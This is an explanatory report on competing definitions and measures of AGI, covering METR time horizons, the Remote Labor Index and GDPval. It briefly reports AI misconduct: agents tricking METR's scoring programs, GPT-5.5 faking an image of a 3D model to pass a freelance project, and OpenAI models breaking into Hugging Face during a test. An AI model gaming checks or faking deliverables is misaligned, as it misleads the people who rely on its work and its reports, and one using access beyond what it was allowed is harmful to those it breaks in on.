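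Evaluators would give a system a range of tasks for each faculty, using private questions that it could not have seen in training. An independent party would audit the tasks and the results. A large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would attempt the same tasks with the same instructions and tools.

For each faculty, the evaluators would then calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms and the uncertainty in that figure. They would not combine the ten percentages into one score. Burnell and colleagues treat a result below the human median on even one faculty as a significant weakness. So far they have illustrated the method only with hypothetical systems, because the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition have large gaps.

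The two DeepMind frameworks can give very different results for the same ability because they compare AI with different people. Suppose 2% of educated adults can program, and an AI programs as well as the median programmer. *Levels of AGI* would place it at the 50th percentile, which is "Competent". In the sample that Burnell and colleagues propose, the AI would outperform the 98% who cannot program and half of the remaining 2%, which puts it at the 99th percentile.

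The definitions also differ on what belongs in the test. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the total score, while Burnell and colleagues leave it out of their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and networks. Hendrycks and colleagues think that using a search tool to make up for poor memory hides the weakness. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, since that is what people use. They acknowledge that if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its ability to search.

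### Combining the scores

Hendrycks and colleagues published the following scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (August 2025). Newer models have since overtaken both, but the scores still show how much a judgment about AGI depends on the rule for combining scores across abilities.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
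| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

With equal weights, the total equals the average expressed as a percentage. By this measure, GPT-5 was more than halfway to AGI and scored more than twice as high as GPT-4.

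If a system must score at least 5 on every ability, both models fail. They would fail with any pass mark above zero, because neither earned a point for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning and retaining new information. The result depends only on a model's lowest score, so it does not reflect any of the progress between the two models.

*Levels of AGI* uses a third kind of rule, which requires a system to reach the standard on most tasks. With a pass mark of 5, GPT-5 narrowly fails this rule because it passes on only five of ten abilities. Lowering the pass mark to 4 would reverse the result, since GPT-5 would then pass on eight.

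The score also depends on how the abilities are weighted. If long-term memory storage counted for 30% of the total and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70% equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to about 44%. Equal weighting is simple, but it still reflects a judgement that speed matters as much as reasoning.

An average can also hide a serious weakness. A system that scored 100% on nine abilities and zero on long-term memory storage would average 90%, the same as a system that scored 90% on all ten. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the first system would have a form of amnesia that severely limited what it could do, so the ten separate scores are more informative than the total.

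An average is useful for tracking progress. Requiring every faculty makes more sense if the claim is that AI could replace a person in any job, since an AI that lacked one faculty couldn't do some jobs. But this is a harder test than the term "human-level" suggests. Half of all people are above the median on any one faculty. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, would be above the median on all of them. People who are good at one thing are often good at others, so the real share would be higher, but most people would still fail the test.

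### Objections to AGI as a goal and a milestone

Some critics think better scoring cannot fix the concept of AGI. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that using the same term gives researchers the false impression that they share a goal. The term also weakens their experiments, because a vague claim is hard to refute and researchers can interpret many different results as progress towards AGI.

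The definitions also contain value judgements that can be mistaken for technical ones. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticise OpenAI's charter for reducing complex social and scientific questions to economic value. They are also sceptical of making AGI a benchmark, because companies and researchers then compete for the top score whether or not it reflects useful ability. They would replace AGI with several specific goals and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them.

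In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no particular level of ability will lead to sudden, dramatic effects. If people define AGI by its economic effects, they can recognise it only in hindsight. If they define it by what a system can do, they can predict little from its arrival, because businesses take years or decades to adopt a new technology and reorganise around it. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with the first nuclear weapons, which were an unmistakable achievement with immediate consequences.

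This argument is strong for economic effects but weaker for harms that do not depend on wide adoption. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test, and no business had to reorganise around them first. But this example does not make AGI a useful milestone either, because the relevant ability was hacking.

Aguilera Briones examined how the definition of AGI affects the claim that current AI qualifies because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on levels of capability, psychological tests or the efficient learning of new skills. Economic definitions could not settle it without evidence that AI was replacing labour, and a sixth position rejected treating AGI as a yes-or-no question.

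Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, and some verdicts may have changed since. The evidence on learning new skills included a set of puzzles that people find easy, on which the best entry in a 2025 competition scored 24%. GPT-6 Astra scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the same series.

Aguilera Briones argues that more evidence about AI's abilities may not end the dispute, because the definitions measure different things. Institutions that adopt a definition should therefore also ask who wrote it, who benefits from it, who certifies the result and who can revise it. The OpenAI–Microsoft clause did badly on these questions because it used OpenAI's own definition, OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI, and until October 2025 it could do so without outside verification.

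The best reply to these critics is that a graded definition at least makes disagreement precise. Two people arguing over whether GPT-5 was AGI could use its scores to find that they agreed about its mathematics and memory, and might disagree only about whether a system that cannot retain what it learns should qualify. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues partly accept this. They credit *Levels of AGI* with avoiding a false impression of consensus, because it called on people to examine their disagreements about goals, predictions and risks.

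The choice of definition also matters less at the extremes of capability. A pocket calculator fails all of these definitions, and a system that outperformed the best people at everything would presumably pass them all. The disputes concern systems in between, which companies and governments have to make decisions about now.

But a precise score may still be a poor guide to what a system can do in practice. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not yet established how each faculty relates to performance on real tasks. They add that a full assessment would have to cover a system's tendencies, such as how readily it takes risks, as well as its abilities.

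The larger problem for a regulator is that neither list of ten abilities has a category for hacking or making biological weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues treat these dangers separately from AGI, as "cyberwarfare AI" and "pandemic AI", and define each by the harm a system could cause. A system could become dangerous in either way while still scoring zero on long-term memory.

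## METR's task time horizons

METR, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, California, produces the best-known time horizons, which measure AI ability in hours of human work. Researchers can track them without agreeing on what counts as AGI. METR still has to choose the tasks, most of which come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) credits METR's chart with helping to prompt calls to slow AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

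### From timed tasks to one number

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The method starts with a set of tasks, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result. The set that METR adopted in January 2026 has 228 tasks, such as writing a function or training a classifier, which take a person up to about 30 hours.

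METR then times people on the tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average and asks them to work as fast as they can. Each task usually gets about four attempts. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to a single slow worker than an ordinary average does. For times of 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes and the ordinary average is 70. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human timings and used an expert's figure.

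Each AI makes six attempts at each task, using software that lets it run commands and edit files. Reviewers look for runs in which the AI tricked the scoring program instead of doing the task, and rescore them.

Finally, METR fits a curve for each AI that relates its chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log<sub>2</sub> *t*

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A higher *α* means a more capable AI, and the log-odds fall by *β* each time the task doubles in length. At *p* = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2<sup>*α*/*β*</sup>. At *p* = 80% the odds are four to one, so the 80% horizon is 2<sup>(*α* − ln 4)/*β*</sup>.

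Suppose an AI attempts ten tasks at each of five lengths, six times each. That makes 60 runs per length, with these invented results:

| Human time | Successful runs out of 60 | Observed success | Fitted success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 minutes | 57 | 95% | 95% |
| 16 minutes | 48 | 80% | 81% |
| 64 minutes | 30 | 50% | 50% |
| 256 minutes | 12 | 20% | 19% |
| 1,024 minutes | 3 | 5% | 5% |

The best fit has *α* ≈ 4.30 and *β* ≈ 0.717. The 50% horizon is 2<sup>4.30/0.717</sup>, or 64 minutes, and the 80% horizon is about 17 minutes.

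The ratio between the two horizons depends only on *β*. It is 3.8 in this example and grows as the curve flattens. *tdko's Shortform* (2025) gives METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The ratio is 5.5, which implies a *β* of about 0.57. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

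A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so an AI's chance on a particular two-hour task can be higher or lower. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AIs. When an AI repeated a task, all its runs ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

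### The record so far

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, had a 50% horizon of about four minutes. AXRP's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, gives 4 hours 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows the horizons of some models released between these two and since.

| Model | METR's figure published | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---:|
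| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 50 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 h |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a work week |

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which means it grew by a factor of about 3.3 per year. By August 2025 the pace seemed to have increased. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), ryan_greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

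METR then began to run out of hard tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. On the new set, time horizons had grown about tenfold per year since 2024, according to the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year*. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains a model using rewards, took up a sizable share of companies' compute spending.

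No slowdown had appeared by November 2026. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, again a factor of ten per year, and relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The tests of research judgement in METR's update gave much weaker results.

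The faster trend may apply only to certain kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically.

METR's measurements can also lag behind model releases. A full evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR had published no figure for several prominent releases of spring 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It publishes results only for models that are already public, so a regulator who wanted to act before a release would need the company to give METR or a similar organisation early access. METR publishes its data and analysis code, so outsiders can check the statistics, but it keeps some of the tasks private.

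### How saturation widens the error

A horizon is easiest to estimate when an AI succeeds on about half of the tasks, with many that it usually passes and many that it usually fails. When the tasks are saturated, the best AIs pass almost all of them, so there are few that they usually fail. The curve then crosses 50% at or beyond the longest tasks, where there is little data to fix its position.

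In the invented example above, suppose a stronger AI passes nearly all the shorter tasks, so that the estimate depends mainly on the ten longest, which each take people 17 hours. If the slope stays at 0.717 and the AI succeeds on 80% of its runs at those tasks, its 50% horizon is about 65 hours. At 90%, the horizon is about 143 hours, so solving one more task out of ten more than doubles the result. If the AI solves all ten, the data put no upper limit on the horizon.

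METR was close to this point in February 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's set had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or over a year of progress at the pace METR later reported, so the estimate could not show whether Opus 4.6 was on the trend, well ahead of it or behind it.

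METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon only as "at least 16 hours", with a wide interval, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Anthropic had restricted access to the model because of its hacking ability. The measure therefore became imprecise for a model that regulators had particular reason to assess.

The same limit affects estimates of the trend. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of software, extrapolates METR's trend and follows METR's rule of excluding any model with a 50% horizon above 16 hours. This keeps unreliable points out of the fit, but it also excludes the strongest models, which would be the first to show whether growth was speeding up or slowing down.

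Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive because several professionals have to spend a week or more on each, and some will fail. METR can instead use an expert's estimate of how long a task takes, but this adds another source of error. Cotra, who now works at METR, doubted in March that the organisation could create enough suitable software tasks to measure AI through the end of the year.

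### A forecast that lasted a few weeks

In January 2026, Cotra tested METR's trend as a forecasting tool. Claude Opus 4.5 then had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours. The horizon had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because recent growth looked faster, Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40.

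The next month, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Going from five hours to 24 takes about 2.3 doublings, and Opus 4.6 alone had apparently covered 1.3 of them. In March, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

The November figure of about 40 hours is well above Cotra's January median and well below the March guess. The comparison is rough, because METR had changed its tasks and the year was not over, but the January forecast now looks less mistaken than it did in March. Cotra had warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally, but it was part of the reason the forecast rose fourfold.

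Forecasts have also been too high. In August 2025, Greenblatt recalled finding the arguments for very fast progress that year reasonably compelling. Such progress might have produced an eight-hour time horizon by then, but GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes.

Small differences in the assumed doubling time lead to very different dates. *The Customer Is the Builder* counts a work year as 2,000 hours. Going from 40 hours to 2,000 takes about 5.6 doublings, which would take 20 months at METR's latest pace (until mid-2028) or almost 40 months at the original pace (until early 2030). Choosing between the two requires a judgment about which period the future will resemble, which can't be determined from the chart.

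The shape of the curve is also uncertain. METR found that exponential growth fitted its data for 2019 to early 2025 much better than linear or hyperbolic growth. Nguyen and Fithian cite a February 2026 analysis by Jonas Moss, which found that METR's data are not enough to distinguish between different trajectories. Other curves can fit past data almost as well as an exponential and still diverge from it later.

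### Does human time measure difficulty for an AI?

In its announcement of the original paper (2025), METR wrote that one reason to measure task length was that AI agents seemed to have most of the knowledge and skill needed for single steps but had trouble stringing many steps together. Longer tasks have more steps and so more chances to fail. How long a task took humans also strongly predicted whether the AIs of the time could do it.

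*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) tested a simple version of this idea on a collection of mathematical programming problems. It assumed that an AI's success rate declines exponentially with the time humans need, as if every extra minute of work carried the same risk of failure. This model produced similar rankings to METR's curve and horizons of the same order of magnitude. But it implies that an AI's 80% horizon is always 32% of its 50% horizon, and GPT-5's was only 18%. The paper also cautions that horizons describe performance on a particular benchmark and depend on the choice of people and tasks.

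Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis, published in October 2026, is the most thorough test of the link between human time and task difficulty. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced log<sub>2</sub> *t* with a flexible curve, *f*(log<sub>2</sub> *t*), that can be steep in some places and flat in others, and fitted one curve for all 26 AIs. To check whether the flexibility helped, they fitted the model on four-fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest. Their method predicted success better than the standard method on all twelve of their scores.

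The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task in that range that takes a person ten times as long is barely harder for an AI. An AI can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both steps look equal on METR's chart. The new method substantially changed the estimates for six AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, most of them from the period of GPT-4, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's published error ranges.

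This is a serious problem for anyone comparing the sizes of early jumps. It matters less for recent models, because the curve is close to straight beyond 30 minutes and the old and new methods give nearly the same results for the strongest AIs. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

Their second model estimates each AI's ability directly from which tasks it passed, without expressing it in hours. After rescaling, these ability scores unexpectedly match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996), and more closely than the corrected horizons do. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of ability on these tasks, even where its labels in minutes and hours are inaccurate.

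The relation may not stay straight for longer tasks. If the curve has another flat stretch between one week and one month, AI could cross that range very quickly, but a steep stretch could take years. METR would see this only after building and testing tasks of that length.

METR's measure is also harder to apply to very long tasks. It counts only work that people cannot easily split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour problems do not make a thousand-hour task. But Cotra observes that human work becomes easier to divide as it gets longer. For example, one person has to debug a single failing test, while teams routinely split a month-long software project into separate parts and almost always split a year-long one.

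If most long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, an AI that can reliably do 80 hours of work might manage projects of any size, with some copies planning and others carrying out the parts. The horizon would then rise without limit and stop being informative. Cotra thinks dividing the work this way probably will not fully succeed, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. A colleague has suggested instead measuring how long a large team of people would need, since dividing the work further would not shorten that time.

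Gregory Lewis's *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) makes the broader objection that no measure of AI has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. Whether progress is "exponential" therefore depends partly on the scale. The objection is correct, and the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found is a good example. But a forecast that AI will finish a specified kind of 40-hour task by a specified year doesn't require equal units, so the objection has little force against it.

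### What depends on the model and what does not

Many of METR's choices affect the horizons but have little effect on their rate of growth. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a user of the forum LessWrong, recalculated the results treating the human times as uncertain, whereas METR normally treats each one as exact and ignores failed attempts. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that some people cannot finish is harder than the successful times suggest. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

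The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because the slope of the line on the chart doesn't depend on the overall scale of the human times. If every human time is too short by the same factor, every AI's horizon is too short by that factor too, and the line moves down with the same slope.

An error that varies with task length would affect the slope. For example, METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger professionals, though ErnestScribbler could not test this. If it did, those tasks would appear shorter than they are for a typical professional, and recent progress would look slower than it was. To settle this, METR would have to release more data about the people it timed.

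In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its use of regularisation, a technique that prevents a fitted curve from following its data too closely. Choices about regularisation matter most for the newest models because they have the fewest informative tasks.

The growth rate is therefore more reliable than any single horizon. This helps with forecasting, but a law that required safeguards at, say, a 100-hour horizon would depend on an estimate of a single horizon, which is less reliable.

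### Clean tasks and messy work

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and precisely specified, so that a program can score them and people and AIs can be compared fairly. Much real work depends instead on earlier conversations, familiarity with an existing system and other people's opinions of the result. In Transformer's *Against the METR graph* (2026), Nathan Witkin objects that readers take the graph as evidence that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, even though the tasks behind it are unrealistic.

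METR accepts much of this criticism. Its original paper found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and later work found that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or freelancer two hours, since someone who knows the project would need less time. It also expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

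METR responds that the growth rate may carry over to other fields even if the level does not. When it applied the method to them, it found similar exponential trends starting from different levels. But a time horizon has little meaning for work where the time a task takes humans is a poor predictor of whether an AI can do it. Nguyen and Fithian note that this was the case for questions about videos, and Mertens and colleagues found the same in 2026 for a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

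Precise instructions also help AI more than the chart suggests. Cotra points to agents that had written a web browser or a C compiler when the best measured horizon was about 12 hours. These projects would take a person weeks or months, but they had unusually exact specifications. The same model can thus have a horizon of more than a hundred hours on one kind of software work and a far shorter one on another.

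Sayash Kapoor, who has argued that AGI is not a milestone, welcomed the more open-ended tasks in METR's November update, according to Newsroom America. He was not surprised that models did worse on them and said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

### OpenAI's own tasks and Naam's critique

The strongest outside check on the benchmark is OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026), which covers real research tasks that staff delegated to coding agents. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents succeeded 46% of the time, up from 23% in March 2026.

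METR's benchmark would suggest a much higher figure. An AI with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a curve as steep as GPT-5's should succeed at about 90% of three-hour tasks.

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. A single success rate for each task length does not show this difference.

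Data that OpenAI published two months earlier show another limit. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a human four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. The Rundown AI reported that OpenAI's success charts also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If many of those tasks failed, the charts overstated how often the agents succeeded.

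In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) used the November data to criticize METR's chart and the forecasts that rely on it. He compared models' 80% horizons on METR's benchmark with those on OpenAI's and Google's internal tasks. METR had not measured all the models involved, so Naam estimated their benchmark horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The estimates were 33 times the horizon on OpenAI's tasks and 41 times the horizon on Google's.

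Naam also estimates an 80% benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours for the most capable model available on 1 September. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons are about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam says OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, so the gap was widening.

Naam lists three replies from critics, one of which is that the ECI may be the wrong basis for estimating METR horizons. METR's own November figure allows a rough check. If GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and the same ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons as GPT-5, its 80% horizon is about 7 hours, or 36 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The estimate of 33 therefore seems reasonable, while 133 is probably too high for a single model's gap.

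Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of its competitors. Naam had little data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable figures. A large lead could explain why OpenAI's results fall short of an estimate for the best model anywhere, but not the factor of 33, because that comparison uses the same models on both sides.

The third reply is that researchers sometimes delegate work that nobody could finish, such as making a flawed idea succeed. By contrast, a person has completed most of METR's tasks, so an AI could in principle pass them. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, no AI could succeed at more than 80%. If 15% were impossible, an AI would need to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. For an AI with a success curve like GPT-5's, this would shorten the 80% horizon by a factor of about 5.5 and the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5.

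Impossible tasks could thus account for much of the gap at 80%. They account for much less of it at 50%, where OpenAI's agents reach roughly two hours and the benchmark gives about 40 hours. Much of the remaining difference may come from messier work and from whose time is measured. METR times people who are new to a task, while an OpenAI researcher who already knows the code would finish the same work faster. A twenty- or thirtyfold gap is also within the several orders of magnitude that METR told readers to expect.

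Naam is therefore right that the benchmark horizon is a poor estimate of how much real research an AI can do unaided. The claim about slower growth is less certain. On a curve with GPT-5's slope, an increase from 23% to 46% at a fixed task length equals about 1.9 doublings of the horizon, or one roughly every four months between March and the autumn. That is close to METR's pace. The estimate is rough, partly because researchers may have delegated harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

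Both findings could be correct if agents became better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones. A company that wants to leave agents unsupervised would then benefit little, because it needs a success rate of 80% or more. An attacker who can try a hundred times and needs only one success would benefit much more.

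## The Remote Labor Index and other measures of economic value

Economic measures of AI estimate what its work is worth to the people who pay for it. Some researchers give AI real paid jobs and judge the results. Others look for effects of AI use on how fast people work, what AI companies earn and how much a country produces. In the year to November 2026, scores on tests of paid work rose very fast, while measured effects on the wider economy stayed small.

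### Freelance projects as a test

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index (RLI) in October 2025. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025, *Remote Labor Index*) bought samples of past work from freelancers, most of them on the online marketplace Upwork. After review they kept 240 projects, including 3D product models, floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. They left out work that requires talking to the client, working in a team or being physically present.

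The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Some much larger jobs raise the averages to 28.9 hours and about $633. The projects total more than 6,000 hours of work, worth about $144,000.

An AI receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished work. Three people compare the result with what the professional delivered and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. A project counts as completed if most of them find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The AI's automation rate is the share of projects it completes.

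Judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, only slightly more than the rate of about 94% expected from two judges who each rejected 97% of submissions at random. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work becomes more complex.

The automation rate counts a $50 logo and a $10,000 animation equally. To take prices into account, the team also calculates "autoflation", the fall in the cost of the whole set of projects if clients use AI wherever it succeeds more cheaply:

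autoflation = 1 − Σ min(*H*, *A*) / Σ *H*

*H* is the professional's price for a project and *A* is the cost of the cheapest successful AI attempt, which counts as infinite if every AI fails. Suppose professionals charge $100, $200 and $700 for three projects, and AI can do only the first, for $10. The automation rate is 33%, but the total cost falls only from $1,000 to $910, so autoflation is 9%. In the index itself, the best agent of October 2025 completed 2.5% of the projects, but those made up only 1.2% of the total value.

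### From 2.5% to 41.3%

That agent, Manus, completed six of the 240 projects. Many failures in the first round were obvious. Evaluators found 36% of AI deliverables incomplete and 18% corrupted, and some videos ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a score of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) put the same result at 16.1% in July. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for the company's newest model, about twice the 20.8% it listed for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

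| Date | Best model | Automation rate | Projects completed, out of 240 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Some of the rise came from better test conditions. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a comparison for the research group Epoch AI, reports that agents in the first evaluations had one hour per project and little relevant software. By mid-2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised drafts as a demanding client would. The models clearly mattered too. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed only 6.3% of the projects under these improved conditions, though it also had a smaller budget than Fable 5.

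The latest jump may reflect better handling of visual material. Fable 5.1, the previous version, had completed 17.9% of the projects. Between the two versions, Anthropic's scores for reading charts rose from 44.8% to 73.4% and for simulated robotics from 27.6% to 64.9%. On AA-Briefcase, another test of knowledge work, the score rose only from 61.5% to 66.1%. Most RLI projects involve images, video or 3D models, so better visual skills could more than double the automation rate without a similar improvement in other office work.

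METR's time horizons do not work for the Remote Labor Index, because AI did not fail more often on projects that had taken a person longer. Models could produce some digital art and code in minutes that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music that a skilled professional would write down quickly.

The Center for AI Safety tried replacing the human judges with an AI judge, which it had adjusted to match human verdicts on earlier models. The AI judge gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, almost three times the rate human judges found. This was partly because the AI judge could not operate professional software well enough to inspect the work. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a 3D bathroom model, and a judge could detect this only by opening the model itself, which was crude. The index therefore still depends on human judges,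 which makes it slow and expensive to run.

### GDPval's different picture

OpenAI released its own test of paid work, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), at about the same time. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product (GDP). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which include preparing a price quotation for medical equipment and a report on an insurance claim. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average.

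The grading is blind. Epoch AI explains that an expert in the field ranks two unlabelled pieces of work, one by the AI and one by a professional. RLI judges, by contrast, know which version is the professional's.

The best model in February 2026 won 60% of these comparisons and tied 14%, so experts preferred its work more than twice as often as the human's. OpenAI later reported that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of comparisons. That is the latest high score, since OpenAI gave no GDPval result when it announced GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026).

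The same models did very differently on the two tests.

| Model | GDPval, wins or ties | RLI, automation rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 71% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

In spring 2026, AI seemed able to do most office tasks as well as an expert if judged only by GDPval, but almost no paid work if judged only by RLI. Brand and Burnham attribute the gap partly to the type of work, since GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which current models do much better than multimedia work.

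They also point out that RLI projects take people longer, but this probably explains little, since success on RLI did not fall with project length. Tasks in APEX-Agents, a test covering banking, consulting and law, take about two hours on average, less than those in GDPval, yet the best score in February was only 30%. Its designers chose tasks that were hard for models and added irrelevant files, whereas GDPval supplies only the files each task needs.

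Presentation may also have raised some GDPval scores. The Decoder noted that early models did much better on slides, spreadsheets and PDFs than on plain text, and suggested that neat layout had swayed the graders.

GDPval and RLI differ less in the progress they show than in the level of performance. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, the odds of matching the professional rose by a factor of 2.3 on GDPval and 2.6 on RLI. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the RLI figure is based on an increase from six successful projects to fifteen, and the test conditions changed. Still, similar improvements in the odds can look very different as percentages when the best models succeed on most tasks in one test and few in the other.

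Both tests compare AI work with a human professional's, so they measure economic value by way of human parity. Neither has an obvious score that means "equal to a person". If two equally good experts competed on GDPval and tied 14% of the time, each would win or tie 57% of the comparisons. GPT-5.5 scores well above that. On the RLI, a second freelancer might not match the first on every project, so 100% is a stricter standard than parity.

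High scores would not show that AI can replace whole jobs either, because each task is fully specified in a single message and its requirements don't change partway through. Brand and Burnham expect success on such tests to shift people's work toward delegating and checking, much as coding agents have done for programmers.

### Trials with working developers

A direct way to measure AI's usefulness is to test whether people finish their own work sooner with it. METR ran such a trial between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. They worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid the use of AI.

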